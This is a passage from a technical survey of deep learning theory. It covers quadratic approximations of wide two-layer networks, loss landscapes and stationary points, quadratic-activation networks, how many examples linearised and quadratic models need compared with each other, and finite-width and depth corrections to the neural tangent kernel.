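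The saddle at Δ = 0 has the same problem. Its second derivative of −1.19 is along a vector whose length can be 100, so the second derivative along a unit vector in that direction is only about −0.0001, and an algorithm has to detect this very slight downward bend among a billion weights. Bai and Lee rely on existing results showing that noisy gradient descent escapes such saddles in a number of steps polynomial in 1/g and 1/δ.

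### Keeping stationary points in the ball

Theorem 2 covers only a ball, and the randomised loss could have stationary points outside it. Bai and Lee's penalty λB⁸, where B is now the (2,4)-norm of the current weight change, rules out distant ones. Along Δ it rises at the rate 8λB⁸. The quadratic loss can fall along Δ at a rate of at most 2, because convexity gives

⟨∇L^Q(Δ), Δ⟩ ≥ 2(L^Q(Δ) − L^Q(0)) ≥ −2

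when the loss is never negative and is at most one for an output of zero. The gap between the two slopes grows no faster than B⁵, so the eighth power eventually beats it. At a stationary point the slopes must cancel, which means that 8λB⁸ is at most 2 plus a small error. Every stationary point therefore has a norm of at most about (1/(4λ))^(1/8), and in a wide enough network the inequality of Theorem 2 holds throughout that ball.

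The penalty's gradient and Hessian add at most λ(C·B⋆⁸ − B⁸) to the right side of the inequality, where C ≈ 8,300 in the proof. Theorem 4 sets λ = (2γOPT + ε)/(C·B⋆⁸), where γ is a freely chosen constant. Every second-order stationary point of the penalised loss then has a penalised loss of at most (1 + γ)OPT + ε and a (2,4)-norm of at most a constant times B⋆.

The constant C greatly increases the required width. For B⋆ = 1, OPT = 0.05, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.2. Then λ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the ball has a radius of about 3.2. Because the width condition contains B²⁰, the required width for ten-dimensional inputs rises from 10⁸ to about 10¹⁶ neurons.

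### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem compares the loss at a stationary point with the loss of Δ⋆, but it does not match the stationary points of the randomised loss to those of L^Q. Lemmas 13 and 14 control derivatives only along Δ and, on average, along s′Δ⋆, so the two losses may differ greatly in other directions. The randomised loss could have many second-order stationary points with no counterpart in L^Q, but any in the ball would have a low loss if OPT is low.

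The theorem does not guarantee that OPT is low. Δ⋆ = 0 is always allowed, and it makes OPT the loss of the untrained network, which is 0.693 for the logistic loss. The theorem then guarantees only that training does not end much above its starting loss. For a useful guarantee, the quadratic model must fit the training data at some Δ⋆ with a small (2,4)-norm, and whether it can depends on the data.

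The theorem does not cover the ordinary loss, but Nichani and colleagues prove a counterpart for their penalised version of it, assuming inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and an activation with bounded derivatives. Their surrogate is f^L + f^Q, and the path above needs a correction because multiplying Δ by √(1 − t²) multiplies f^Q by 1 − t² but f^L by about 1 − t²/2. The corrected path shrinks the useful part of the linear term's weights a second time and adds t² times the matching part of the good solution. This gives an inequality of the same form as Theorem 2, again by averaging over random signs in the analysis.

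Their corollary is that any point with a gradient norm of at most m^(−1/2) and no Hessian eigenvalue below −m^(−3/4) has a penalised loss of order ε. They also prove that noisy gradient descent reaches such a point in a number of steps polynomial in m. Standard results on escaping saddles do not apply directly because the curvature of the eighth-power penalty is unbounded, so they first show that the iterates stay in a bounded region.

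The result requires a width of at least n⁴ d^(26(k+1)/3) ε^(−22/3), where n is the number of examples and k is the degree of the polynomial that the linear term fits. For k = 1, d = 10, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10³⁶ neurons. The result removes the artificial objective, but at these widths it shows only what is possible in principle.

### Networks that are exactly quadratic

How much of the required width is due to the approximation, and how much to the landscape of the quadratic model? Networks with the activation σ(t) = t² help to separate the two. Their output is

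f(x) = Σ_r a_r (w_r·x)² = xᵀAx, with A = Σ_r a_r w_r w_rᵀ

The second-order expansion is exact around any weights, so there is no remainder to control.

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, set every a_r to 1 and add ordinary weight decay. They prove that if the network has at least as many neurons as input dimensions, every local minimum is global and every saddle has a direction of negative curvature. The result holds for any data set and any convex loss with a continuous second derivative.

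d neurons are enough to make every second-order stationary point a global minimum. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_r, and let M be the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to A. The gradient with respect to W is 2WM, so WM = 0 at a stationary point. If W has rank d, then M = 0, and the point is a global minimum because the loss is convex in A. If W has lower rank, some unit vector u, with one entry per neuron, satisfies uᵀW = 0. Adding t·u_r·v to each w_r, for any vector v, then changes A by exactly t²vvᵀ. The second derivative along this direction is 2vᵀMv, which is nonnegative for every v at a second-order stationary point. Together with WM = 0, this is the condition for A to minimise the loss over all matrices that the network can represent.

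The argument has the same structure as the one for L^Q, except that here d neurons make the cross term exactly zero. In Bai and Lee's model, the factor σ″(w_{0,r}·x) changes with the input, so no single d × d matrix describes f^Q, and they have to average the cross term away over many neurons.

Du and Lee also show that fewer than d neurons suffice with an arbitrarily small random quadratic penalty, provided that k(k+1)/2 > n for k neurons and n examples. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 input values each, so 316 neurons meet this condition. The corresponding row of the table above lists a width of 2.8 × 10¹⁹ for Bai and Lee's theorem. The theorem therefore needs most of its width to make a general network behave like its quadratic term.

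With every a_r equal to 1, the output can never be negative. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, allow output weights of both signs, as Bai and Lee do. For networks with at least 2d neurons and at least d output weights of each sign, they prove the same two properties for the squared loss without any penalty. They also settle the question of OPT in this setting by showing that, for almost every set of inputs, the global minimum of the training loss is zero whatever the labels are if n lies between d and a small constant times d².

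Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, prove that bad local minima exist in quadratic networks in general. They show that training can easily escape these minima if the network has at least d neurons and receives the squared length of each input as an extra term. This term adds a multiple of the identity to A, and a large enough multiple makes any symmetric matrix positive semidefinite, so d neurons of one sign suffice instead of 2d. They extend the result to deep quadratic networks.

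For approximate stationary points, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues give an explicit bound. They assume Gaussian inputs and labels from another quadratic network, and set all the output weights to the same value v. With g and δ as before, and N for the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the labelling network's matrix, the loss is at most

(g/√v) · max(√(1 + 14N), 4g/√v) + δN/(2v)

If v = N = 1 and g = δ = 0.01, this is 0.044. If v = 1/√m, as in Bai and Lee's network, g is multiplied by m^(1/4) and δ by √m, the same factors as before. So the need for such precise stationary points comes from the 1/√m scaling and would remain even if the quadratic approximation were exact.

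*Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) proves convergence to zero loss without second-order conditions. The labels again come from a quadratic network, whose weight matrix W* has rank d. Every stationary point of rank d has zero loss, by the argument above, and no weight matrix of lower rank has a loss below a certain barrier. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error of the best lower-rank matrix is between 2 and 3 times the fourth power of the smallest singular value of W*. Gradient descent with small steps that starts below the barrier stays below it, so it converges to zero loss. If W* is random and the network has more than a constant times d² neurons, a suitable multiple of the identity is a starting point below the barrier.

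Gamarnik and colleagues also point out that with fewer than d(d+1)/2 examples (55 for d = 10), some weights have zero training loss but predict new inputs badly. This limits what such landscape results imply, including that of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, who guarantee a zero minimum only for values of n below this number.

All these theorems keep the output weights fixed. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2021) classifies the stationary points when all weights and biases are trained, the input is one-dimensional, and the target is a straight line on an interval. With quadratic activation, every local minimum is again global. At every saddle, the network outputs a constant equal to the target's value at the middle of the interval.

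### Plateaus of stationary points

Outside the neighbourhood of a random start, wide networks with other activations can have bad local minima. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describe one way these minima arise. They start from a stationary point of a narrow network and replace one neuron with several copies that have the same incoming weights, dividing the neuron's output weight v among the copies in proportions λ_j that sum to one. For any such proportions, the wider network computes the same function and is also at a stationary point, so the original point becomes a plateau of stationary points with the same loss.

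Whether a point on the plateau is a minimum depends on what Ding and colleagues call the inner Hessian of the original neuron. For the squared loss this is

H = v Σ_i (f_i − y_i) σ″(w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ

which is the residual part of the loss Hessian for that neuron's incoming weights. With two copies, move the first by λ₁u and the second by −λ₀u. The output does not change to first order, so the Gauss-Newton part contributes nothing, and the loss changes by ½λ₀λ₁ uᵀHu. As with the random signs, opposite moves cancel the linear effect and leave the quadratic one.

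If the narrow network was at a local minimum with non-zero loss, there are three main cases:

- If H is positive definite, the wide network is at a local minimum when all the proportions are positive, and at a saddle otherwise.
- If H is negative definite, it is at a local minimum when exactly one proportion is positive and all the others are negative, and at a saddle otherwise.
- If H has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the plateau is a saddle.

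If the narrow network was at a saddle, every point on the plateau is also a saddle. Widening a network this way tends to create directions that lower the loss, but it does not remove every bad minimum. In the positive definite case, a network of any width has local minima with the narrow network's loss.

This does not contradict Theorem 4, because Ding and colleagues train both layers on the unpenalized loss and their plateaus are far from a random start. With d = 10 and m = 10⁸, the starting weight vectors have a length of about 3. Making all the neurons identical would take a weight change of (2,4)-norm above 300, but the ball in the worked example for Theorem 4 has a radius of only about 3.

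In small experiments, gradient descent from a random start rarely ends in a bad minimum once the network is moderately wide. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with softplus activations, a smooth version of ReLU, on 100 ten-dimensional examples labeled by a network of the same kind. Every run with 13 or more neurons reached a global minimum.

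## What quadratic models can learn that linear ones cannot

With enough neurons, the linearised model and the quadratic model can both fit a training set, but they may need very different numbers of examples to reach a low loss on new inputs. For some simple targets, the quadratic model needs about d times fewer examples, where d is the input dimension.

### How an operator norm enters the bound

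Attach a random sign ξ_i to each of the n training inputs. A class of functions that can match arbitrary signs can also fit noise. The standard bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new inputs is therefore proportional to the largest average of ξ_i f(x_i) that any function in the class can reach. For the quadratic term f^Q, this average is

(1/(2√m)) Σ_r a_r Δ_rᵀ S_r Δ_r, with S_r = (1/n) Σ_i ξ_i σ″(w_{0,r}·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ

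Bai and Lee bound each term by ‖S_r‖·‖Δ_r‖², where ‖S_r‖ is the operator norm of S_r, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If the weight change has (2,4)-norm B, then Σ_r ‖Δ_r‖²/√m is at most B², so the average is at most ½B² max_r ‖S_r‖.

The linearised model depends on the weight change only to first order, and the same argument applied to it gives a Euclidean length. For a matrix, this length is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a d × d matrix has eigenvalues of similar size, its Frobenius norm is about √d times its operator norm. For example, if n = 10,000 inputs of length one are spread evenly in d = 100 dimensions, and we ignore the factor σ″, the Frobenius norm of S_r is about 1/√n = 0.01 and its operator norm is about 2/√(nd) = 0.002. If all the inputs lay along one line, the two norms would be equal.

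For inputs of length one, the resulting bound on the gap is

B²M/√n + 1/√n

up to constants and logarithms, plus the error of the coupling between the network and f^Q, which vanishes as the width grows. M is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ. It is never above 1, and it falls to about 1/√d when the inputs are evenly spread and n is at least of order d. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the bound, so a factor of √d in the bound becomes a factor of d in the examples.

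### The product of two coordinates

In the noisy 2-XOR problem, the input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the product x₁x₂, and the other d − 2 entries are noise. The label is also a difference of two squares,

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

and f^Q can produce squares directly. Take the activation max(t, 0)³/6, whose second derivative averages about 0.4 over the starting weights. Move every neuron of sign +1 by c·m^(−1/4) times the vector (1, 1, 0, …, 0), and every neuron of sign −1 by c·m^(−1/4) times (1, −1, 0, …, 0). In a wide network, f^Q is then close to 0.4c²x₁x₂, which equals the label if c² = 2.5. The (2,4)-norm of this weight change is √5, or about 2.2, in any dimension.

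These inputs have length √d, which multiplies the main term of the bound by d. With M = 1/√d, that term becomes B²√(d/n), so reaching a gap of ε requires on the order of d/ε² examples. If the bound contained the Frobenius norm instead, reaching the same gap would require on the order of d²/ε² examples.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that the linearised model cannot do as well on a rotated version of the problem. The first two coordinates are (±1, 0) with label +1 or (0, ±1) with label −1, all four equally likely, and the remaining coordinates are random signs. The predictors have the form Σ_i β_i K(x_i, x), where K is the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network. With n ≤ d² training examples, every such predictor misclassifies at least a fixed fraction of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ over the training examples.

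For inputs of equal length, K depends only on x·z, so reordering the coordinates of both inputs does not change it. When d = 100, the kernel therefore cannot favour x₁x₂ over the other 4,949 products of two different coordinates. It can fit the training labels by combining many irrelevant features, but such a fit does little to predict the labels of new inputs.

An ordinary ReLU network with a small weight-decay penalty avoids this, because four neurons are enough to compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which has the right sign on every input in the rotated problem. Wei and colleagues show that, with n training examples, a network at the global minimum of the penalised logistic loss misclassifies a fraction of at most about √(d/n) of new inputs, so order d examples suffice. (The theorem's wording gives O(d²), but its bound and the abstract imply order d.) Their proof that noisy gradient descent reaches this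 minimum covers only infinitely wide networks.

Bai and Lee's guarantee covers finite networks, but for inputs of norm √d, the largest term in their width condition is d¹²/ε⁴. That is 10²⁸ neurons for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The lower and upper bounds also apply to slightly different networks, since the lower bound is for ReLU networks with both layers trained and the upper bound is for networks with a smooth activation and one layer trained.

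### Polynomials and fixed kernels

Bai and Lee also compare the models on a single polynomial α(β·x)^p, where p is 3 or any even number, with evenly spread inputs of length one. Ignoring logarithms, the numbers of examples that suffice for a loss of order ε are

- linearised model: p²α²‖β‖^{2p}/ε²
- randomised network: p³α²‖β‖^{2p}/(dε²)

The ratio is p/d, so for p = 4 and d = 100 the bound for the randomised network is 25 times smaller. Both figures are upper bounds, so this does not prove that its actual requirement is smaller. The same caveat applies to the paper's third example, a sum of q squares in orthogonal directions, where the bounds are d²q²/ε² and dq²/ε² for inputs of length √d.

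*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a lower bound on the squared error of any method based on a rotationally invariant kernel, one whose value does not change when both inputs rotate together. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. If the number of training examples n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some small δ > 0, then for large d the method's error is at least that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, which fits a kernel predictor with a penalty on its norm, reaches that error once n exceeds d^(ℓ+δ). The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights is rotationally invariant at any depth, so adding layers does not let a linearised model beat this bound.

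For the single polynomial α(β·x)^p with evenly spread inputs of length one, β·x is typically ‖β‖/√d, so a target of order one requires α²‖β‖^{2p} to be of order d^p. For fixed p and ε, Bai and Lee's upper bounds on the number of examples then become d^p for the linearised model and d^(p−1) for the randomised network. The lower bound for fixed kernels is d^(p−δ), so the reduction by nearly a factor of d appears to be real for these inputs, although Bai and Lee's loss has bounded slope and the lower bound is for squared error. When p = 4, a kernel method with too few examples misses the purely quartic part of the target, which is about a quarter of its variance.

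The same theorem proves an advantage only for targets with few directions. Kernel ridge regression learns every quadratic function from slightly more than d² examples, and Bai and Lee's bound for a sum of q squares, dq²/ε², exceeds d² once q is above about √d. For d = 100, the advantage is therefore proven only for targets with fewer than about ten directions.

Width limits the linearised model even when data are unlimited. If the number of neurons lies between d^(1+δ) and d^(2−δ), a two-layer network linearised in its first-layer weights does only as well as the best quadratic polynomial. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with d = 30 and d = 50, using a ReLU shifted by 0.5. On the cubic target Σ_j (x_j³ − 3x_j), the linearised model did no better than a constant prediction, although ordinary two-layer networks with order d neurons can approximate that function well. On a quadratic target,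 the linearised model's error seemed to fall towards zero as the number of examples grew.

### A kernel that changes during training

These lower bounds apply to a kernel chosen before training, which is what the linearised model has. In the quadratic model, the first derivative of the output at weight change Δ is ∇f(w₀) + H_fΔ, so the tangent kernel depends on how far and in which direction the weights have moved. For f^Q alone it is

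K(x, z) = (x·z/m) Σ_r σ″(w_{0,r}·x) σ″(w_{0,r}·z) (Δ_r·x)(Δ_r·z)

which is zero at the start and grows in the directions the neurons take.

In the 2-XOR example, suppose the network is wide and has activation t²/2, so that σ″ = 1. The linearised model's kernel is then proportional to (x·z)². For d = 100, its predictors can combine all 5,050 products x_jx_k, squares included, without favouring any coordinate. Once the neurons have moved along (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0), the kernel of f^Q is proportional to (x·z)(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂). Its predictors combine only the 199 products that contain x₁ or x₂, which means that far fewer examples can determine the right combination. Researchers call this kind of change in the kernel feature learning.

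### Small initial weights and sudden learning

Whether the change matters depends on the size of the initial weights. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, expand a layer around zero weights instead of around a random starting point. They treat the layer as a sum over interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads, and assume that it is three times continuously differentiable and that each unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights are zero. Then

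f(W) = f(0) + Σ_r w_rᵀ A(x) w_r + O(‖W‖³)

where the matrix A(x) depends only on the architecture and the input. With P = Σ_r w_r w_rᵀ, the tangent kernel of the quadratic part is 4 Tr(A(x)A(z)P). Small initial weights make P small, so the kernel starts near zero and must grow many times over before the loss can fall.

Ziyin and colleagues also analyse layers with an added linear term, scaled so that the initial kernel is of order one. If A(x) shrinks as the layer widens, and any interaction between different units shrinks faster than one over the width, the kernel stays constant while the loss falls, and the layer behaves like its linearised model. If A(x) does not shrink with width, the kernel can change as fast as the loss.

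In some of the cases they solve exactly, the features do not affect one another, and each eigenvalue z of P grows independently according to

z′ = z(g − Cz)

where g and C depend on the data. Growth is proportional to z itself, so an eigenvalue that starts at a small z₀ stays near zero until about time (1/g) ln(g/(Cz₀)), then rises quickly to g/C. With C = 1 and z₀ = 0.0001, a feature with g = 1 appears at about t = 9.2 and one with g = 0.5 at about t = 17.0. The loss drops twice, with a plateau between. With z₀ = 10⁻⁸ the times are 18.4 and 35.5, so smaller initial weights lengthen the plateaus. A linearised model cannot show this under gradient flow on the squared loss. Its loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, which falls fastest at the start.

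If g and the strengths of the features both follow power laws, the separate drops merge into a smooth power law in training time. Ziyin and colleagues assume those power laws rather than derive them. A tanh network they built to satisfy the assumption followed the predicted curve, but a standard tanh network trained on the raw input did not.

They also trained a two-layer network, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer alongside their quadratic forms, using gradient descent, momentum and Adam. At an initial weight scale of 0.01, the quadratic form matched every network almost exactly, but at 0.2 the difference was visible. The labels came from another quadratic form, which favours the approximation. Some plateaus in their experiments do not appear in the quadratic model, and they attribute these to cubic and higher terms.

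This expansion is much less expressive than Bai and Lee's f^Q. For a two-layer network Σ_r v_r φ(u_r·x) with φ(0) = 0, it gives φ′(0) Σ_r v_r (u_r·x), which is linear in the input. It can reproduce the timing of learning but cannot learn x₁x₂. f^Q can learn x₁x₂ because it expands around random weights, where the activation has curvature.

### Learning rates with quadratic activations

Networks with the activation t² are exactly quadratic, and there are sharper estimates of how their error falls with data and width. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) study Gaussian inputs and a target that is a weighted sum of squares along q orthogonal directions, centred to have mean zero. The weight on the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−α). Their algorithm uses each example once, keeps the neurons' weight vectors orthonormal, and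 fits the vectors' scales and rotation in a short final step.

If α is above 1/2, a few directions account for most of the target. The network then needs about d examples, times a power of log d, to reach the lowest error its width allows, whereas fixed-kernel methods need order d². If α is below 1/2, the network needs about dq^(1+α) examples, which is fewer than d² only if q^(1+α) is smaller than d. For α = 0.4 and d = 100, that means at most 26 directions, ignoring logarithms. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that about dq examples are enough.

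As in the small-weight dynamics above, the network finds the directions one at a time, the j-th after a time proportional to j^α. For α above 1/2, the error after t units of training, each proportional to log d steps, is of order

(ηt)^(−(2α−1)/α) + m^(−(2α−1))

where η is the learning rate. When α = 1 this is 1/(ηt) + 1/m, so training for longer stops helping once ηt is well above the width.

When a network reuses a fixed set of noisy examples, each extra neuron can also fit noise, which adds error. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, study the global minimum of the squared loss with weight decay, for a target matrix whose eigenvalues fall as j^(−γ). With weak weight decay and more than order d examples, the error first falls with the width m as m^(−(2γ−1)) and then rises as md/n, where n is the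 number of examples. The best width is about (n/d)^(1/(2γ)), where these two terms balance. For γ = 1, d = 100 and n = 10,000, that is about ten neurons, with an error of order 0.1. At the best width, the error falls with n at the fastest rate that any method can achieve. Girardin and colleagues derive these rates with methods from statistical physics and confirm them in simulations with d = 400, but the rates have not been rigorously proved for networks narrower than d.

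## Deep networks: how depth and width set the size of the error

Most of the theorems so far are for networks with a single trained hidden layer, where the output Hessian only links weights of the same neuron. In a deeper network, a weight in the first layer affects every later layer, so the Hessian has entries linking every pair of layers. At any fixed depth, the error of the linearised model still shrinks with width, but the constants in the error bound grow quickly with the number of layers. If depth grows in proportion to width, the error may not shrink to zero.

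### The output Hessian of a many-layer network

Liu and colleagues study fully connected networks with L hidden layers of m neurons each:

α^(l) = σ(W^(l) α^(l−1)/√m), f = vᵀα^(L)/√m

Here α^(l) holds the values of the neurons in layer l, α^(0) is the input, and all weights start as independent standard Gaussians. Differentiating f twice gives terms of the form

Σ_k (∂f/∂α_k) T_k

where k runs over the neurons of one layer, ∂f/∂α_k is the output's sensitivity to neuron k, and the matrix T_k holds second derivatives of that neuron's value. A neuron can curve in its own weights or in its inputs, which earlier weights control, and it also depends on products of the two. In each case the norm of the sum is at most the largest sensitivity times the largest value of Σ_k |xᵀT_k z| over unit vectors x and z.

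Curvature in the inputs shows why the second factor stays bounded. If |σ″| ≤ β, the sum is at most

(β/m) Σ_k |w_k·x| |w_k·z| ≤ β‖W‖²/m

An m × m standard Gaussian matrix has a norm of about 2√m, so this is about 4β whatever the layer's width. The random weights also spread the output's sensitivity evenly over the neurons, so the largest sensitivity to any one neuron is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The Hessian norm is therefore also of order 1/√m, as with one hidden layer.

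The depth enters through the constant. Suppose that a layer's output changes by at most Λ times the change in its inputs or weights. Liu and colleagues multiply the largest sensitivity by

L(L²Λ^{2L} + LΛ^L + 1)

With Λ = 1, the constant is 39 at three layers and 1,110 at ten. But a tanh layer with weights W/√m has Λ of about 2, the norm of its weight matrix, which raises the constant to about 1,800 at three layers and 10⁹ at ten.

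The bound also worsens with the distance R that the weights may move. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) show that it grows as R^{3L}/√m, up to logarithms and constants, so the linearisation error is at most of order R^{3L+2}/√m. From this they derive a width that keeps the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue above a chosen positive value throughout the ball of radius R, so that gradient descent can reach zero loss. That width grows as nR^{6L+2} for n examples. Doubling R multiplies it by about a million for three hidden layers and by 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for ten. These are upper bounds, and a real network may tolerate much larger moves.

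### Arbitrary feedforward graphs

The same bound covers convolutional networks, where the number of channels plays the role of width, and residual networks, where each layer adds its output to its input. Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, extend it to any network whose connections contain no loops. Neuron v computes

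f_v = σ_v( (1/√in(v)) Σ_u w_{uv} f_u )

where u runs over the neurons that feed v, and in(v), the in-degree, is their number. The width m is now the smallest in-degree of any neuron beyond the first layer. Assuming that no in-degree exceeds some fixed power of m, they prove that the output Hessian has norm at most of order (log m + R)^{L²}/√m, where L is the longest path from input to output. The exponent is worse than before for long paths: 100 instead of 30 when L = 10.

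The earlier argument fails on such graphs because its bounds grow with the largest in-degree. Zhu and colleagues instead write the Hessian of a neuron's input as a sum of fixed matrices with random Gaussian weights as coefficients. Because the weights have random signs, the sum grows as the square root of the number of terms, and the factor 1/√in(v) cancels that growth. A neuron therefore passes on the curvature of its inputs without amplifying it by its in-degree, and adds new curvature of order 1/√in(v), which is largest where the in-degree is smallest.

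A layer with a single neuron prevents linearity, as described earlier. A few neurons of small in-degree do not prevent it if neurons of large in-degree vastly outnumber them, because the larger group dilutes their effect on the output. Zhu and colleagues expect the result to extend to attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, but leave the proof to future work.

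They tested the theory on three-layer networks in which each layer feeds all later ones, after deleting each connection with probability one half. On ten images, the relative change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/√m for widths m from 2 to 4,096. This is slower than the 1/m rate that Lee and colleagues measured in fully connected networks.

### Why depth divided by width matters

All these bounds keep L fixed while m grows. To see what happens when both grow, take a fully connected ReLU network whose starting weights have variance 2/m, the usual choice for keeping signals at a constant size. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by

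(2/m) Σ_k max(g_k, 0)²

where the g_k are independent standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. Within a layer, the fluctuations average out over m neurons. Across layers the factors multiply, so after L layers the mean square of the product is (1 + 5/m)^L ≈ e^{5L/m}. With unequal widths, L/m becomes the sum of 1/m_l over the layers, so one layer of 10 neurons counts as much as 100 layers of 1,000.

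Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that the tangent kernel at a single input x inherits this growth:

E[K(x,x)²] / E[K(x,x)]² ≃ exp(5L/m)

where ≃ means equal up to constant factors that do not depend on L or m. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, find the exact limit when L and m grow with a fixed ratio λ = L/m. If the input dimension stays fixed, it is

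(e^{5λ}/(2λ)) · (1 − (1 − e^{−4λ})/(4λ))

A kernel that varies from one random start to another does not by itself harm the linearised model, which uses the actual network's kernel. The harm comes from the kernel changing during training. For an input of length one in d dimensions, Hanin and Nica prove that the first gradient step on that input changes the kernel by an average fraction of

≃ (L²/(md)) exp(5L/m)

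per unit of learning rate. If the input's entries are instead of order one, their general expression loses the factor 1/d. The average kernel is then 1.5L, which limits the learning rate to about 1/L, so the change in a single stable step is of order (L/m)exp(5L/m). The table applies these formulas to three networks.

| Network | L/m | exp(5L/m) | Limiting ratio of moments | Standard deviation of K ÷ mean | First-step change, up to constants |
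|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers of 100 neurons | 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 20 layers of 300 neurons | 0.067 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 3 layers of 10,000 neurons | 0.0003 | 1.0015 | 1.001 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

In the first network, the infinite-width kernel is a poor guide to the kernel at any particular random start, and a single training step can change the kernel substantially. Hanin and Nica also point out that such networks are numerically unstable to train unless L/m is fairly small. They conjecture that for some small but non-zero values of L/m, the network is stable and its kernel can still adapt to the data.

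The kernel's behavior also depends on the variance of the starting weights, which Seleznova and Kutyniok write as σ_w²/m. They distinguish three phases for ReLU. At σ_w² = 2, the case above, the kernel's variability grows exponentially with L/m. Above 2, gradients grow from layer to layer, and the expected relative change in the kernel at the first step tends to infinity as L and m grow together. Below 2, the squared length of the gradient shrinks on average by a factor of σ_w²/2 for each layer it passes back through, so only the last few layers affect the kernel. Extra layers add almost nothing to its variability, and the kernel becomes deterministic and stays constant in the first step. But when Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks of 20 layers and 300 neurons on handwritten digits with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, the kernel changed noticeably even at σ_w² = 1.

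### The equations that the kernel obeys

The first step shows that the kernel moves. Following it further requires the chain of kernels from Huang and Yau described earlier. Let r_i be the residual on example i. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

f′(x) = −(1/n) Σ_i K(x, x_i) r_i

K′(x, z) = −(1/n) Σ_i K₃(x, z, x_i) r_i

K₃′(x, z, u) = −(1/n) Σ_i K₄(x, z, u, x_i) r_i

and so on without end. The third-order kernel measures how a small gradient step on u changes K(x, z):

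K₃(x, z, u) = ∇f(z)ᵀ H_f(x) ∇f(u) + ∇f(x)ᵀ H_f(z) ∇f(u)

K₃ is zero for a linear model. For the two-layer network with fixed signs and a single training input of length one, the kernels are short sums over the neurons:

K = (1/m) Σ_r σ′²

K₃ = (2/m^{3/2}) Σ_r a_r σ′² σ″

K₄ = (2/m²) Σ_r (2σ′²σ″² + σ′³σ‴)

where every derivative is evaluated at w_r·x. The signs a_r make K₃ a sum of m randomly signed terms, so its typical size is 1/m. In K₄ the signs appear squared and vanish, so K₄ is 1/m times an average that does not fade. In general, each pair of further inputs costs a factor of 1/m.

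Written out in full, the bound on the error from freezing the kernel of p inputs, as a root mean square over the training outputs, is of order

(1 + t) t^{p−1} min(t, n/λ_min) / m^{p/2}

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix. With m = 10,000, t = 10 and n/λ_min above 10, this is 0.11 for a frozen tangent kernel and 0.0011 for a frozen K₄, ignoring constants. Huang and Yau treat the depth as one of those constants and do not track it. Hanin and Nica suggest that expansions in 1/m can become expansions in L/m.

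Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, find the same ratio for the predictions of a trained network: nearly all of the leading finite-width corrections to the infinite-width prediction scale as L/m. These corrections come from the variance of the kernel and from how its derivatives correlate with the network's outputs.

### The quadratic model and the cubic term

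The simplest model with a moving kernel is the quadratic one. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin write it as

f(x) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(x) + (ε/2) Σ_{j,k} w_j w_k ψ_{jk}(x)

with fixed functions φ_j and ψ_{jk} and a small constant ε. For a network expanded around its starting weights, w is the weight change, and the φ_j and εψ_{jk} are the first and second derivatives of the output. As described earlier, the kernel of such a model moves with its weights, here in proportion to ε. When ε is small, one can solve for the predictions as a kernel method plus a correction, so they call this a nearly-kernel method.

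When the activation is smooth, the quadratic model misses part of the 1/m correction. In K₄ above, the term 2σ′²σ″² comes from the quadratic model and σ′³σ‴ comes from the cubic term of the expansion, and both are of order 1/m. The norm bounds are smaller for the cubic term, but they describe a worst-case direction that gradient descent does not follow. In a single network, the quadratic term typically changes the kernel by order 1/m, with a random sign. Averaging over random starts removes most of this change, leaving the part of K₃ that correlates with the initial output. The cubic term's contribution remains after averaging because its sign is consistent.

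The activation sin t gives exact numbers. Pair the neurons as Bai and Lee do, so that the initial output and K₃ are both zero, and train on one input of length one with target 1. The kernel starts at 0.568 in a wide network. Solving the three equations above to leading order gives a total change of K₄/(2K²), which splits as follows:

| Source | Change in the kernel |
|---|---|
| Quadratic model | +0.78/m |
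| Cubic term | −1.37/m |
| Full network | −0.60/m |

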